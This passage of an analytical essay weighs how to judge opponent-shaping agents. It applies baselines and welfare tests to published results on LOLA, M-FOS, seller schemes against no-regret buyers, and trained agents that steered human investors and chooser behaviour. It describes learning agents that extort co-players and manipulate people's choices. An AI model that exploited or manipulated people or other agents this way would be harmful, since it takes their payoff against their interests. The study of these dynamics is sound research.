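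Shapers can also learn to reach nearly this result. In the prisoner's dilemma that Lu and colleagues use, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2. Two of their shapers playing each other averaged −1.01 each, and two naive learners averaged −1.98. A naive learner facing a shaper averaged −2.14, which is 0.16 worse than in a naive pair but 1.13 worse than in a pair of shapers. A judge who used the naive pair as the baseline might dismiss the loss as minor.

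The benchmark, however, depends on who its shapers trained with. Lu and colleagues warn that shapers learning only from each other are unstable, so they trained theirs mostly with naive learners at first and gradually replaced these with copies of the shaper. If the judge used the shapers that Meulemans and colleagues trained only with each other, the benchmark would be close to mutual defection, and extortion would look generous by comparison.

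The results for Chicken are even more sensitive to the method. In Lu and colleagues' version, two drivers who swerve get 0 each, a driver who swerves alone gets −1, and each driver gets −100 in a crash. Shapers using the method of Foerster and colleagues tend to go straight to make the other driver swerve, and a naive learner averaged −0.97 against them. When two of these shapers played each other, they crashed most of the time and averaged −85.96 each, so the naive learner did about 85 a round better than a shaper did in its place. But two of Lu and colleagues' own shapers averaged −0.01, while a naive learner facing one of them averaged −1.03, about 1 a round worse.

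A low peer benchmark does not excuse the shaper. If the co-player does better than two drivers who keep crashing, that shows only that mutual threats are dangerous, and the shaper still forced the co-player to swerve. A high benchmark is easier to defend, since two equally capable agents reached that outcome. Even so, the co-player may never have had the option of becoming a shaper. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that defending against extortion with ever more sophisticated learning methods would raise computing costs, which could widen existing inequalities in access to AI. The peer benchmark therefore measures how much the co-player lost because of the difference in ability, but does not show whether it could have avoided that loss.

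### Does this baseline condemn everything?

A common-sense objection to using the best achievable payoff as the standard is that almost every outcome falls short of it. If the standard is 4, a tit-for-tat shaper whose co-player gets 3 has left it 1 a round worse off, so mutual cooperation counts as exploitation. The shaper also gets 3, so by the same standard the co-player is exploiting the shaper. The two payoffs can't total more than 6, so at least one player always gets less than 4, and every possible outcome would count as exploiting somebody.

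One reply is to compare the co-player's payoff only with outcomes that the shaper could also accept. This helps only if an acceptable outcome must give the shaper more than its security payoff. If the shaper will accept its security payoff of 1, the co-player could get as much as 3.67, so mutual cooperation still falls short by 0.67. The objection then still applies, because the players can't both get 3.67.

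If an acceptable outcome must also leave the shaper at least as well off as the co-player, the standard falls to 3. Tit-for-tat then passes, and the extortioner falls short by 1.2. The main advantage of this standard over 3.67 is that both players can meet it at once. Requiring equal payoffs makes sense in the donation game because the players are in identical positions. When their positions differ, the judge needs a theory of fair shares to decide what the shaper should accept.

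The payoff a shaper could get by exploiting its co-player can't determine what the shaper should be willing to accept. Someone defending the shaper could object that an extortioner already getting 3.4 has no reason to accept 3. But if the judge considered only outcomes that give the shaper at least 3.4, the co-player's best achievable payoff would be 1.8, exactly what it got. For a harsher extortioner that gets 3.66, the co-player's best would be 1.02, again exactly what it got. The judge would therefore clear every extortioner whose co-player always cooperates, and would hold the shaper to a lower standard the more it took.

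Some evidence also suggests that shapers can settle for mutual cooperation without losing out. Stewart and Plotkin simulated populations of 100 players who copied successful strategies. Populations that started with extortion moved to generous strategies, which aim at mutual cooperation and take most of the loss when it fails. The successful strategies were not too generous, though. By their formula, a donation-game strategy that always returns cooperation can forgive at most about two defections in seven and still resist replacement in a large population, so the shaper that forgives half would not last. In very small populations, strategies that mostly defect did best. A shaper that deals with a single naive learner is in a similar position, so nothing in the game forces it to settle for the mutual cooperation payoff of 3, although it can.

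## Pareto improvement, total welfare and the division of the gain

After choosing a baseline, the judge can apply a welfare criterion. Most judgments about shaping use one of three criteria, and an outcome that satisfies one can fail another.

### Three tests

Let $u_s$ and $u_c$ be the payoffs of the shaper and the co-player in the episode, and $b_s$ and $b_c$ their payoffs in the baseline.

- **Pareto improvement:** $u_s \ge b_s$ and $u_c \ge b_c$, and at least one player gets strictly more.
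- **Total welfare:** $u_s + u_c > b_s + b_c$.
- **Division of the gain:** the shaper's share of the surplus, which is

$$\frac{u_s - b_s}{(u_s + u_c) - (b_s + b_c)}$$

The Pareto test depends only on whether each payoff rose or fell, not by how much. Like the floor test, it therefore passes the extortioner that leaves its co-player with 1.02, if the baseline is mutual defection. It fails a shaper that gains 2 while its co-player loses 0.01.

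The test also protects whatever each player had in the baseline, however they obtained it. Suppose the extortion in the opening example has lasted so long that the judge takes it as the baseline. A switch to mutual cooperation would then fail the test, because the extortioner would lose 0.4.

The total welfare test doesn't depend on who gets what. Every cooperative move in the donation game adds 2 to the total, whoever makes it, so the test amounts to counting cooperative moves. The total is 4 whether both players cooperate half the time and get 2 each, or one always cooperates and gets 0 while the other never cooperates and gets 4.

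The shaper's share doesn't depend on the size of the gain, so taking half of 0.02 counts the same as taking half of 4. The share is also hard to interpret when one player loses. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment that moved the players from 1 each to 3.96 and 0.10, the surplus was 2.06 and the shaper gained 2.96. Its share was 144 per cent, because it gained the whole surplus plus the 0.90 that the co-player lost.

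The shaper's share of the surplus can be meaningless when the surplus is close to zero. In the Chicken experiment, the shaper gained 0.98 over the naive-pair average and its co-player lost 0.99, so the surplus is −0.01 and the shaper's share is −9,800 per cent.

In a zero-sum game, the total payoff never changes, so the surplus is always zero, there is no share to calculate, and no change can be a Pareto improvement. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis use "surplus" differently, to mean what the shaper wins beyond the value of the game, all of which comes from the co-player.

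It makes sense to check first whether any player lost. If nobody lost and somebody gained, the total must have risen, and the judge only has to ask how the players divided the gain. If somebody lost, the total shows whether the winner gained more than the loser lost, provided the judge can compare the two amounts.

### Adding one player's payoff to another's

A judge who adds 3.96 and 0.10 gives a unit of payoff the same weight whichever player receives it. If each of the co-player's units instead counts four times as much as one of the shaper's, the baseline total is 1 + 4 = 5 and the shaped total is 3.96 + 0.40 = 4.36, so the same episode lowers total welfare by 0.64. Shaping raises the total only when the weight on the co-player's units is below 2.96/0.90, or about 3.3.

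The Pareto test doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change whether that player gains or loses.

The division test does depend on the units in which payoffs are measured. The extortioner in the opening example took three quarters of the surplus, but the split is even if each of the co-player's units counts three times as much as one of the extortioner's.

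The case for equal weights is strongest when the payoffs are money and the players are about equally rich. It is weaker when the payoffs are training rewards, because the scale of a reward is a convention. Multiplying all of a learner's rewards by ten doesn't change how it ranks its policies, but it makes the learner count ten times as much in a sum of payoffs. Equal weights are the natural choice for two copies of the same model playing a symmetric game, though the justification is the symmetry of the situation rather than any measurement of welfare.

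If players can transfer payoffs, the total has a clearer meaning. A shaper that ends with 3.96 could transfer 0.90 to its co-player, which would leave them with 3.06 and 1.00. Economists call an outcome that allows this a potential Pareto improvement. After the transfer, the weighted total would be higher than in the baseline whatever weights the judge used. But the co-player is compensated only if the shaper makes the transfer, and the shapers in these experiments had neither a way nor a reason to do so.

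### A seller and a buyer who learns

A market gives a cleaner example of total welfare rising while the co-player loses, because both sides' payoffs are money. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item each round to a buyer who learns how much to bid. The buyer's value for the item changes at random from round to round.

Suppose the buyer's value for an item is 1, 3 or 4 with equal chance each round. A seller who charges a fixed price of 3 makes a sale two times in three and earns 2 a round on average. A price of 1 would earn 1, and a price of 4 would earn 4/3, so 3 is the best fixed price. The buyer gains 1 when its value is 4 and nothing otherwise, an average of 1/3. Together they get 7/3. The item is worth 8/3 to the buyer on average, and the remaining 1/3 is lost because there is no sale when the value is 1.

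Braverman and colleagues call a learner mean-based if it almost never chooses an action whose running total of payoffs is well below the best action's. Exponential weights is one example. The buyer keeps separate running totals for each of its possible values.

A simple scheme shows how a seller can use this. The buyer can bid 4 or nothing. For the first quarter of the rounds, a bid of 4 gets the item for free, and after that it costs 4. The buyer's behaviour depends on its value:

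- With a value of 4, the buyer gains 4 each time during the free period and breaks even afterwards, so it keeps buying.
- With a value of 3, it gains 3 each time during the free period and then loses 1 each time it buys. Because the paid period is three times as long, its running total reaches zero only at the very end, so it also keeps buying.
- With a value of 1, it gains 1 each time and then loses 3 each time. Its total reaches zero a third of the way through the game, and it stops.

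The seller averages about 2.11 a round, compared with 2 from the best fixed price. The buyer averages 1/3 under both, so the scheme is a Pareto improvement. If the free period covers 26 per cent of the rounds instead of 25, the seller averages about 2.09 and the buyer 0.36, so both do strictly better than under the fixed price. Braverman and colleagues end by asking whether a buyer could ever benefit from learning in an exploitable way. The buyer in this example can, provided the seller uses this scheme.

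However, Braverman and colleagues prove that the seller can earn much more by offering more bids, each cheap at first and expensive later. The seller can time the price changes so that the buyer buys in every round and gains almost nothing. In our example, the seller's average approaches 8/3 and the buyer's approaches 0.

| | Seller | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best fixed price | 2 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
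| Free period of 26 per cent | 2.09 | 0.36 | 2.45 |
| Nearly full extraction | 2.67 | 0 | 2.67 |

Compared with the fixed price, full extraction raises total welfare by 1/3 because the buyer now gets the item even when its value is only 1. The seller gains 2/3 and the buyer loses 1/3, so a utilitarian who counts both sides' money equally approves, but the change isn't a Pareto improvement. Full extraction passes the floor test because the buyer still gets its security payoff of 0, which it could get by never bidding. If the baseline is no trade, full extraction counts as a Pareto improvement, with the seller taking the entire gain.

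The average also doesn't show which buyers lose. Braverman and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same if there are several buyers, each with a fixed value, and one arrives at random in each round. With the fixed price, the buyers who value the item at 1 and 3 gain nothing, and the buyer who values it at 4 gains 1 with each purchase. The buyer who values it at 4 therefore bears the whole loss under full extraction.

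#### Conditions of the result

The figures of 8/3 and 0 are limits. The theorem guarantees the seller any chosen fraction of the value below 100 per cent, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as the game gets longer. The proof assumes values between 0 and 1, so to apply it we divide everything in our example by 4. The seller can fix the whole schedule in advance, without knowing how likely each value is or reacting to the buyer's bids.

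Two other conditions matter more. One is that the buyer learns in the mean-based way. Braverman and colleagues construct a different no-regret learner, and no seller facing it can average more than the best fixed price earns, apart from a vanishing amount. This learner compares its bids with one another and also checks whether it would have done better by bidding as it did when its value was lower. In the simple scheme with a free quarter, the mean-based buyer with a value of 3 would have averaged about 0.67 by stopping when the buyer with a value of 1 stopped, but it kept buying and ended with no gain.

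The other condition is that the buyer considers bids above its own value. In the simple scheme, it has to bid 4 when the item is worth only 1 or 3. In many common auction formats, such a bid is never better than bidding the true value, so a sensible buyer would rule it out. Braverman and colleagues give a linear program that computes the most a seller can earn from a no-regret buyer who never overbids. With values of 1, 3 and 4, the maximum is 2, the same as with the fixed price, and the buyer keeps its 1/3. With other values, the seller can still earn more than with the fixed price, but it can't always take nearly everything.

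Because of these conditions, the result doesn't show that learning buyers always lose everything, but it is still relevant in practice. Braverman and colleagues cite research finding that most advertisers on the search engine Bing bid consistently with no-regret learning, though this doesn't establish that the advertisers' methods are mean-based. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the extraction result to auctions with several mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution.

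### Gains and losses outside the pair

The total also depends on whose payoffs the judge adds up. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 1 − *Q*, where *Q* is their combined output. If each firm's output is a best reply to the other's, both produce 1/3, the price is 1/3, and each earns 1/9.

Now suppose one firm commits to producing 1/2 in every round while the other learns. The learner's profit from producing *q* is *q*(1/2 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 1/4. The price falls to 1/4, the committed firm earns 1/8, and the learner earns 1/16.

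The lower price also benefits the customers. Their gain, called consumer surplus, is the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid, here *Q*²/2. The table includes a third case, in which the shaper teaches its co-player to share a monopoly, so that each firm produces only 1/4.

| | Shaper | Co-player | Consumers | Both firms | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot Nash | 1/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 0.222 | 4/9 = 0.444 |
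| Leader and learning follower | 1/8 | 1/16 | 9/32 | 0.188 | 15/32 = 0.469 |
| Shared monopoly | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.250 | 3/8 = 0.375 |

If the record covers only the two firms, the leader's commitment looks bad by every test, because the follower loses and the firms' joint profit falls. Once the judge includes the consumers, total welfare rises, because they gain 0.059 while the firms together lose 0.035.

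The shared monopoly is a numerical example of the earlier case of two sellers who keep their prices high. The firms split a gain of 0.028 equally, but consumers lose 0.097, so total welfare falls. The shaper earns 1/8 in both cases, so we can't tell from its payoff alone which one it has brought about.

By Deng and colleagues' theorem, this commitment should earn the leader nearly its Stackelberg value, here 1/8, against any no-regret follower, if the firms choose from a finite list of outputs and none of the follower's outputs is weakly dominated. The follower never gains by producing more than 1/2, so we can leave those outputs off its list. On a suitable grid, every remaining output is the unique best reply to some output of the leader, so none is weakly dominated.

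The customers' gain doesn't undo the follower's loss, just as later cooperation among shapers doesn't compensate the learners they extorted. But a claim that shaping raised total welfare is incomplete unless the total includes everyone affected, so the judge should say who is counted.

### One shaper that maximises and one that equalises

Researchers can use these criteria to judge a shaper after the fact, but they can also build a criterion into the shaper's goal. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) did this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, using a ten-round trust game in which people played the investor and a trained agent played the trustee. In each round, the investor receives 20 units and decides how many to send to the trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to return.

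Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded how 232 people invested when repayments were random. People generally invested more after the trustee had returned a larger share. The researchers trained a small neural network to imitate these investors, then used it to train two shapers. Each shaper could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of what it received. The first shaper's reward was its own earnings. The second was rewarded only at the end of the game, and its reward was higher the closer the two players' total earnings were.

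The researchers then tested the earnings-maximising shaper on 209 people and the equalising shaper on 155, paying them a cent for each unit they earned. The maximiser earned more than either the equaliser or the random trustee, and the gap between the two players' earnings was smaller with the equaliser than with the maximiser or the random trustee (p < 0.001 for both differences).

The maximiser began with high repayments to gain the investor's trust, then cut them sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. When an investor put in very little early on, it returned up to 75 per cent to encourage a larger investment. The equaliser also made generous early repayments when investments were low, but later repaid in proportion to the amount invested, and investments rose over the game.

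The payoffs in this game separate total welfare from its division unusually well. If the investor sends *x* and the trustee returns *r*, the investor gets 20 − *x* + *r* and the trustee gets 3*x* − *r*. The total is 20 + 2*x*, so it depends only on the investment, and the repayment determines how it is divided. A trustee can raise the total only by persuading investors to send more.

An equal result can still be a bad one. If the investor sends 5 and gets nothing back, both players end the round with 15. If the investor sends all 20 and gets half of the tripled amount back, both end with 30. The equaliser's reward would be the same for both outcomes, although the first leaves the investor below the security payoff of 20 from keeping the money, and the second produces twice the total of the first.

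Players can also earn equal amounts without sharing the gain equally. Dezfouli and colleagues report that when a person invested about 10 units, the equaliser returned around 30 per cent, which left each player with about 20. The investor would have had 20 without investing, so the trustee took almost the whole surplus. Even if the investor invests everything and each player ends up with 30, the investor gains 10 and the trustee gains 30. The trustee's share of the gain is then three quarters, the same as the extortioner's in the opening example.

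Which of these counts as fair depends on whether the investor's initial 20 units belong to the investor or are part of what the players have to divide. Under the equaliser's goal, they are part of what is divided, but a judge who uses the security payoff as the baseline counts them as the investor's own. The division test can't show which view is right, so a judge who calls the second shaper fair has to defend the baseline as well as the equal split.

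The experiment shows that one training method can steer people toward different goals, and the outcome changes with the goal. It doesn't show that the equaliser made investors better off, because the gap in earnings can shrink while both players earn less. The random trustee isn't a naive learner, so comparing against it doesn't provide a naive-pair baseline. A fuller test would compare each investor's earnings with the 200 units they could have kept over ten rounds.

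In another of their experiments, the shaper had no earnings to add to the person's. The shaper decided when each of two squares would give a reward, and 157 people chose repeatedly between the squares. It had to allocate 25 rewards to each square, and its goal was to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It tended to make the other square's rewards available when people were unlikely to choose that square, and people chose the target 70 per cent of the time.

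People received a cent for each reward, while the shaper's score was a count of choices, so the sum of the two has no meaning. The Pareto test still applies to the person's side, but it requires knowing whether people found fewer rewards than they would have with an unmanipulated schedule. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, applied the same method to language models. The share of target choices, which measures the shaper's success but not the models' losses, rose from 57 to 93 per cent for GPT-4 and from 38 to 94 per cent for Gemini-1.5.

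### When a study reports only totals

A loser is easiest to overlook under the total welfare test. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated economy with, by default, five companies and three investors. Over 100 simulated years, the companies decide how much to spend on reducing climate risk, and the investors decide which companies to fund. Each company would prefer the others to pay, because all of them benefit from a lower risk.

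Duque and colleagues found that agents trained with Advantage Alignment, a shaping method, ended with more total wealth than agents trained with PPO, even when the PPO agents had extra incentives to fund climate-conscious companies. The shapers spent less on reducing climate risk but reached the same final level of risk, because they spent the money when it had the most effect. Wealth was also more evenly spread, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and rises with inequality.

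As in the common-pool experiment, a higher total doesn't mean everyone gained, even if inequality also falls. If one company's capital falls from 8 to 6 while another's rises from 2 to 6, the total rises from 10 to 12 and inequality disappears, but the first company has lost a quarter of its capital. Duque and colleagues report total wealth, spending on climate risk, the final risk and the Gini coefficient. They also plot the companies' capital in simulated runs, but they don't list payoffs for each company and investor.

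If the companies are interchangeable at the start and chance decides which one becomes rich, each company's expected capital is an equal share of the companies' total capital. A rise in that total is then good for every company in advance, which is a reasonable argument that it doesn't matter which company came out ahead. But the reported total also includes the investors' cash, so it could rise while either the companies or the investors lost as a group.

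The total also comes from a modified game. In the original simulation, Duque and colleagues found little difference between selfish and climate-conscious agents, so they made spending on climate risk 70 times as effective to create a conflict between private and collective interests. The size of the gain is therefore weak evidence about actual markets. Because every agent in the shaping condition was a shaper, the study also can't show how a shaper affects a naive co-player.

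Duque and colleagues tested the obvious way to maximise total welfare, which is to reward every agent with the sum of all the payoffs. This worked with up to two companies and two investors, but in larger groups the PPO agents trained this way settled on worse outcomes than the shapers did. Duque and colleagues suspect that agents in larger groups find it too hard to tell how their own actions affected the sum. Rewarding agents for total welfare therefore doesn't guarantee the highest total, and a judge still has to measure what each agent got.

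## One set of episodes judged by every baseline and criterion

"Model-Free Opponent Shaping" (Lu et al., 2022) reports results for several shapers, each playing the same prisoner's dilemma against the same kind of naive learner. Only the shaper changes between episodes, so the verdicts of the different baselines and criteria are easy to compare. Lee and colleagues have since published a newer method, but the 2022 results are still a useful worked example because the game is simple enough to check every step.

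### The experiment

The payoffs are the ones Foerster and colleagues used: −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for a lone cooperator. This is another donation game. Each player starts at −2, and cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. A learner therefore gains by cooperating only when its partner's probability of cooperating is more than 50 percentage points higher after the learner cooperates than after it defects.

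A policy here is a list of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Lu and colleagues calculated each player's expected payoff directly from the two policies, without simulating matches, and counted each round 4 per cent less than the one before. Both players start with random policies and update them 100 times, with the naive learner taking one gradient step at each update. Each experiment was run 10 times, with 4,096 pairs of players in each run. The payoffs appear to be averages over all 100 updates, so they include the period in which the shaper was still teaching the learner to cooperate.

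The first shaper is LOLA, Foerster and colleagues' method, which predicts the co-player's next learning step. In this experiment it has a perfect model of how the naive learner learns. The second is M-MAML, which Lu and colleagues adapted from earlier work. It chooses its starting policy for its long-term effect on the co-player, then learns as a naive learner does. Most of the starting policies it found were close to tit-for-tat.

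M-FOS is a small neural network that takes both players' current policies as input and outputs a completely new policy for the shaper at each update. It can therefore switch from rewarding cooperation to constant defection in one update, while the naive learner's policy changes only slightly. Lu and colleagues trained the network with PPO and, separately, with a genetic algorithm, which makes many random variants of a network and builds the next generation from the best. The two versions treated the naive learner quite differently, so they count here as separate shapers.

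### Four episodes and their verdicts

Two naive learners got −1.98 each, for a total of −3.96. The security payoff and the one-shot Nash payoff are both −2, so comparing a payoff with −2 tests it against both baselines. Mutual cooperation would give each player −1. The peer benchmark is close to this, since two M-FOS agents mostly played tit-for-tat with each other and got −1.01 each.

| Shaper | Payoffs (shaper, co-player) | Co-player gets at least −2? | Pareto improvement over naive pair? | Total (naive pair −3.96) | Co-player's share of surplus | Co-player's shortfall from −1 |
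|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | −1.30, −1.52 | Yes | Yes | −2.82 | 40% | 0.52 |
| M-MAML | −1.25, −1.28 | Yes | Yes | −2.53 | 49% | 0.28 |
| M-FOS (genetic algorithm) | −0.745, −1.69 | Yes | Yes | −2.435 | 19% | 0.69 |
| M-FOS (PPO) | −0.51, −2.14 | No | No | −2.65 | −12% | 1.14 |

The shares use the naive pair as the baseline. With LOLA, for example, the shaper gained 0.68 and the co-player 0.46, so the co-player received 40 per cent of the 1.14 surplus. With the PPO version of M-FOS, the shaper gained 1.47 and the co-player lost 0.16, so the co-player's share of the 1.31 surplus was negative.

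All four shapers achieved higher total welfare than the naive pair, and the first three episodes were also Pareto improvements over it. Only the PPO version of M-FOS left its co-player below the security payoff. No episode reached the total of −2 that mutual cooperation would give.

In the first two episodes, LOLA and M-MAML got less than the −1 that mutual cooperation gives each player, so both players in each episode would have gained from moving to mutual cooperation. In the last two, both versions of M-FOS got more than −1 and would have lost from that move, so part of what their co-players lost relative to mutual cooperation went to M-FOS.

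The episode with the genetic algorithm is the most disputable. It passes every test against the naive pair and the security payoff, and it has the highest total payoff in the table. But compared with mutual cooperation, the shaper did 0.255 better and the co-player 0.69 worse. The co-player's 19 per cent share of the surplus also suggests exploitation, even though that share is measured against the naive pair too.

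### Why the total favours a shaper that did harm

The PPO version of M-FOS has a higher total than LOLA, −2.65 against −2.82, although LOLA's co-player gained 0.46 and the M-FOS co-player lost 0.16. To see why, it helps to work out how often each player cooperated. If the shaper cooperates in a fraction *s* of rounds and the co-player in a fraction *k*, then

- shaper's payoff: −2 − *s* + 2*k*
- co-player's payoff: −2 − *k* + 2*s*

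The two payoffs in each episode therefore determine both rates, with earlier rounds counting slightly more because of the discount.

| Shaper | Shaper cooperates | Co-player cooperates | Cooperative moves per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 55% | 63% | 118 |
| M-MAML | 73% | 74% | 147 |
| M-FOS (genetic algorithm) | 63% | 94% | 157 |
| M-FOS (PPO) | 40% | 95% | 135 |

Each cooperative move in this game adds 1 to the players' total payoff. The PPO version of M-FOS cooperated in 15 fewer rounds per hundred than LOLA did, but its co-player cooperated in 32 more than LOLA's co-player did, so the total was 0.17 higher per round. The shaper's payoff was 0.79 higher. The co-player's was 0.62 lower, because it made more cooperative moves, which reduce its own payoff, and received fewer from the shaper.

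This ranking depends on weighting both players' payoffs equally. LOLA ranks higher if a unit of the co-player's payoff counts more than about 1.27 times (0.79/0.62) as much as a unit of the shaper's. The comparison with the naive pair is much less sensitive to the weights. The PPO version of M-FOS improves on the naive pair's weighted total until the co-player's units count about nine times as much as the shaper's.

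The genetic-algorithm version of M-FOS also ranks above M-MAML on the total, although M-MAML's co-player got 0.41 more than M-FOS's did. M-MAML and its co-player shared the surplus almost equally because they cooperated almost equally often.

The cooperation rates also show whether the co-player got at least its security payoff of −2, which requires the shaper to cooperate at least half as often as the co-player does. The PPO version's co-player cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds, so the shaper would have had to cooperate in at least 47 per cent, but it cooperated in only 40 per cent.

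### How the co-player fell below its security payoff

Lu and colleagues plotted how M-FOS treated a naive learner over an episode. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was mostly cooperating. It then alternated between defecting and an extortionate policy, which still rewards cooperation, and the learner's policy swung in response.

Round figures show how this can push a learner below −2. Suppose the learner cooperates in every round. In two matches out of three, the shaper cooperates 65 per cent of the time after the learner cooperates and never after it defects. The learner gets −3 + 2 × 0.65 = −1.7 in those matches, more than it would get by defecting. In the third match the shaper always defects and the learner gets −3. The learner's average is −2.13 and the shaper's is −0.43, close to the actual −2.14 and −0.51.

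The learner could have got at least −2 by always defecting. It didn't because it takes only one gradient step after each match. When the shaper switches to defecting, the learner's best reply changes immediately, but one step isn't enough to reach it. By the time the learner has become noticeably less cooperative, the shaper can go back to rewarding cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives the same explanation.

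To check this, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against a co-player that sees the shaper's next policy in advance and takes a thousand gradient steps before playing, enough to come close to its best reply. Switching to defection no longer works, because the co-player will defect in the same match. The shaper can profit only from a policy that the co-player still cooperates with after training against it, and the most profitable policies of this kind are extortionate.

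M-FOS learned such a policy. It usually answered defection with defection and cooperation with cooperation. When Lu and colleagues plotted the two players' payoffs against each other, the points lay close to a straight line that favoured the shaper, as they do under a zero-determinant strategy. The shaper averaged −0.71. If the co-player made its best reply, which is to cooperate in every round, the shaper cooperated in 71 per cent of rounds and the co-player averaged −1.58.

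On those figures, the episode is a Pareto improvement over the naive pair. The co-player gets about 24 per cent of the surplus, but still 0.58 less than it would get from mutual cooperation. The shaper did worse than it had against the naive learner, where it had gained 0.20 from the learner's slow adjustment.

### Choosing between two versions of M-FOS

In their main results, Lu and colleagues list whichever version of M-FOS earned the higher payoff. This is a normal way to present a new method, but it matters for judging how M-FOS treats its co-players. In all three pairings with other methods, the co-player earned less against the listed version than against the other one.

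| Co-player | Trained with PPO (M-FOS, co-player) | Trained with genetic algorithm (M-FOS, co-player) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.745, −1.69 |
| M-MAML | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |

The difference is largest against LOLA. The PPO version ended close to mutual cooperation, while the genetic-algorithm version pushed LOLA below its security payoff. The main results include only the genetic-algorithm result, and Lu and colleagues describe M-FOS as the first learning algorithm to exploit LOLA, which is true only of that version. Selecting results by the shaper's payoff tends to make a method look more exploitative than it usually is, so a judge should ask for results from every version the researchers trained.

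### Which verdicts could be noise

Lu and colleagues give no error bars. With 4,096 pairs of players in each run, random differences in the starting policies should mostly average out, but each run also trains a new shaper, and some shapers turn out better than others.

In *Meta-Value Learning*, Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023) got different numbers for M-FOS than Lu and colleagues, so they trained 30 M-FOS shapers with Lu and colleagues' code and settings to check. They also tested LOLA and their own implementation of M-MAML. Each player in their naive pairs got −1.99.

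| Shaper | Lu and colleagues | Cooijmans and colleagues | Total in the re-run | Co-player's share in the re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | −1.30, −1.52 | −1.36, −1.38 | −2.74 | 49% |
| M-MAML | −1.25, −1.28 | −1.40, −1.52 | −2.92 | 44% |
| M-FOS | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.56, −2.02 | −2.58 | −2% |

The M-FOS shapers in the re-run are most likely the PPO version, because they scored −1.02 against LOLA, almost the same as Lu and colleagues' PPO version did.

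The co-player's average of −2.02 in the re-run has a standard error of 0.06, the typical amount by which chance moves an average. With 30 shapers, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.33 across trained shapers, so an average over 10 runs, as in the original experiment, would have a standard error of about 0.10.

It is therefore doubtful that the co-player really fell short of its security payoff of −2. Its payoff was 0.14 below −2 in the original experiment, or about 1.4 standard errors, and 0.02 below in the re-run, or about a third of a standard error. The failed Pareto test is doubtful for the same reason, because the naive pair's payoff is so close to −2. Neither experiment establishes that this shaper left its co-player worse off than a naive partner would have.

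Both experiments show that the co-player gained almost nothing. In the re-run, its share of the surplus was between about −12 and 6 per cent (two standard errors either way), far below the share it got against LOLA or M-MAML. The gap between M-FOS and mutual cooperation is also much too large to be due to chance. So is the rise in total welfare, since all four totals are at least 1.1 above the naive pair's.

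It is less certain that M-FOS has a higher total than LOLA. The difference was 0.17 in the original experiment and 0.16 in the re-run, where the standard error of the M-FOS total could be as high as 0.09. Neither result would therefore be convincing alone, but two separate sets of shapers gave nearly the same difference. In the re-run, M-FOS had the highest total of the three methods, and its co-player had the lowest payoff.

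LOLA and M-MAML changed order, and here differences in setup probably matter more than chance. M-MAML's co-player did 0.24 better than LOLA's in the original experiment and 0.14 worse in the re-run, where the standard errors are 0.01 to 0.02. Cooijmans and colleagues wrote their own version of M-MAML and trained these pairs for 300 updates instead of 100. They also found that Lu and colleagues had tested M-MAML on the wrong player's side in Matching Pennies, but that error doesn't affect the prisoner's dilemma, which is the same from both sides.

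Nobody seems to have repeated the genetic-algorithm version against a naive learner. If its shapers vary as much as the others did, the co-player's gain of 0.29 over the naive pair is nearly three standard errors, so the Pareto improvement is probably real.

The prisoner's dilemma results of Khan and colleagues are clearer evidence that a shaper can push a naive learner below its security payoff. With the same payoffs, their version of M-FOS got −0.6 and its co-player got −2.3, with a standard deviation of 0.14 across 20 co-players. Their single-network shaper got −0.1 and its co-player got −2.8, with a standard deviation of 0.05. These standard deviations measure variation across co-players, not across newly trained shapers, but the second co-player's shortfall of 0.8 is hard to attribute to luck. Both episodes total −2.9, so the total doesn't distinguish them, although the second co-player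 lost more than twice as much as the first relative to mutual defection.

Cooijmans and colleagues' own shaper, which changes its policy only in small steps, produced a borderline case. It got −0.55 and left the naive learner with −2.00. This is close to the harshest extortion possible in this game, where the shaper's payoff approaches −0.5 and the co-player's approaches −2. At two decimal places, the co-player's payoff matches the security payoff but is 0.01 below the naive pair's, so the episode fails the Pareto test by the smallest margin the figures can show.

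### The same tests in the Coin Game

Lu and colleagues also paired M-FOS with a naive learner in the Coin Game, on a three-by-three grid. M-FOS has no access to the co-player's policy here, so it relies on a record of the previous match. Both players use PPO.

| Pair | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 4.25 each | 8.50 |
| M-FOS and a naive learner | 44.26, −24.62 | 19.64 |
| Two M-FOS agents | 20.56 each | 41.12 |

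Compared with two naive learners, the shaper gained about 40 and the co-player lost about 29. Total welfare more than doubled, so the episode passes the total-welfare test, but it fails the Pareto test by a wide margin. The co-player's share of the surplus is −259 per cent. Here a modest change in the weights reverses the verdict on total welfare, because the weighted change in welfare becomes negative once each of the co-player's units counts about 1.4 times as much as the shaper's.

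The co-player's payoff was about 45 lower than when two M-FOS agents played each other, and the total payoff was more than 50% lower. The results include no estimate of the co-player's security payoff, so a judge can't apply the floor test.

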